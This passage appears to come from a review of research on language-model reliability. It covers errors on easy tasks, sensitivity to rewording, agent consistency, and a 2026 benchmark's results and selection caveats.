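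In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared how difficult questions were for people and for several families of language models. They also measured how often the models avoided questions and how much their answers changed when the questions were reworded. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions that was free of errors, although people might reasonably expect a model that solves hard problems to be safe on easy ones.

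### Easy tasks and newer models

Both studies used models that are now old, but more recent work still finds that human difficulty only roughly predicts model difficulty. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. GPT-4.1 solved 31% of the puzzles where all three judgments were wrong and 79% of those where all three were correct. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong, so rejecting inputs that people find hard would discard many of its correct answers.

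Finding the easy tasks on which a model is fully reliable requires tests without wrong labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised existing benchmarks for this purpose and proposed looking for the hardest benchmark on which a model makes no mistakes. Its mathematics tests range from single calculations to high-school problems.

Small changes in wording can also lower performance. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) required models to succeed on several close variants of each prompt. Their success rate was up to 61.8% lower than their ordinary accuracy, with the largest drop in a small Qwen3 model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

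The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 prompts. One task is to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Four people attempted each original without tools, and the researchers kept only the originals that at least three of them solved. A language model graded the models' answers against a reference answer. A second model checked the answers marked wrong and judged only 3% of them possibly correct.

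The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which required correct answers to all four prompts in a family on each of four tries. If each of the 16 attempts had an independent 97% chance of success, only 0.97^16, or about 61%, of families would pass. The errors must therefore cluster on particular prompts, a pattern that a detector could look for. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

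As with OODBench, the way the prompts were selected makes the test harder. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from an initial group failed on it, so the results do not show how often models fail on easy tasks in general. But 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so those models' errors did not affect the selection.

The people in the study were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining original prompts, less often than the best models were across all prompts. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to solve the same prompt repeatedly, so nobody knows whether a typical person would meet the test's consistency standard for models.
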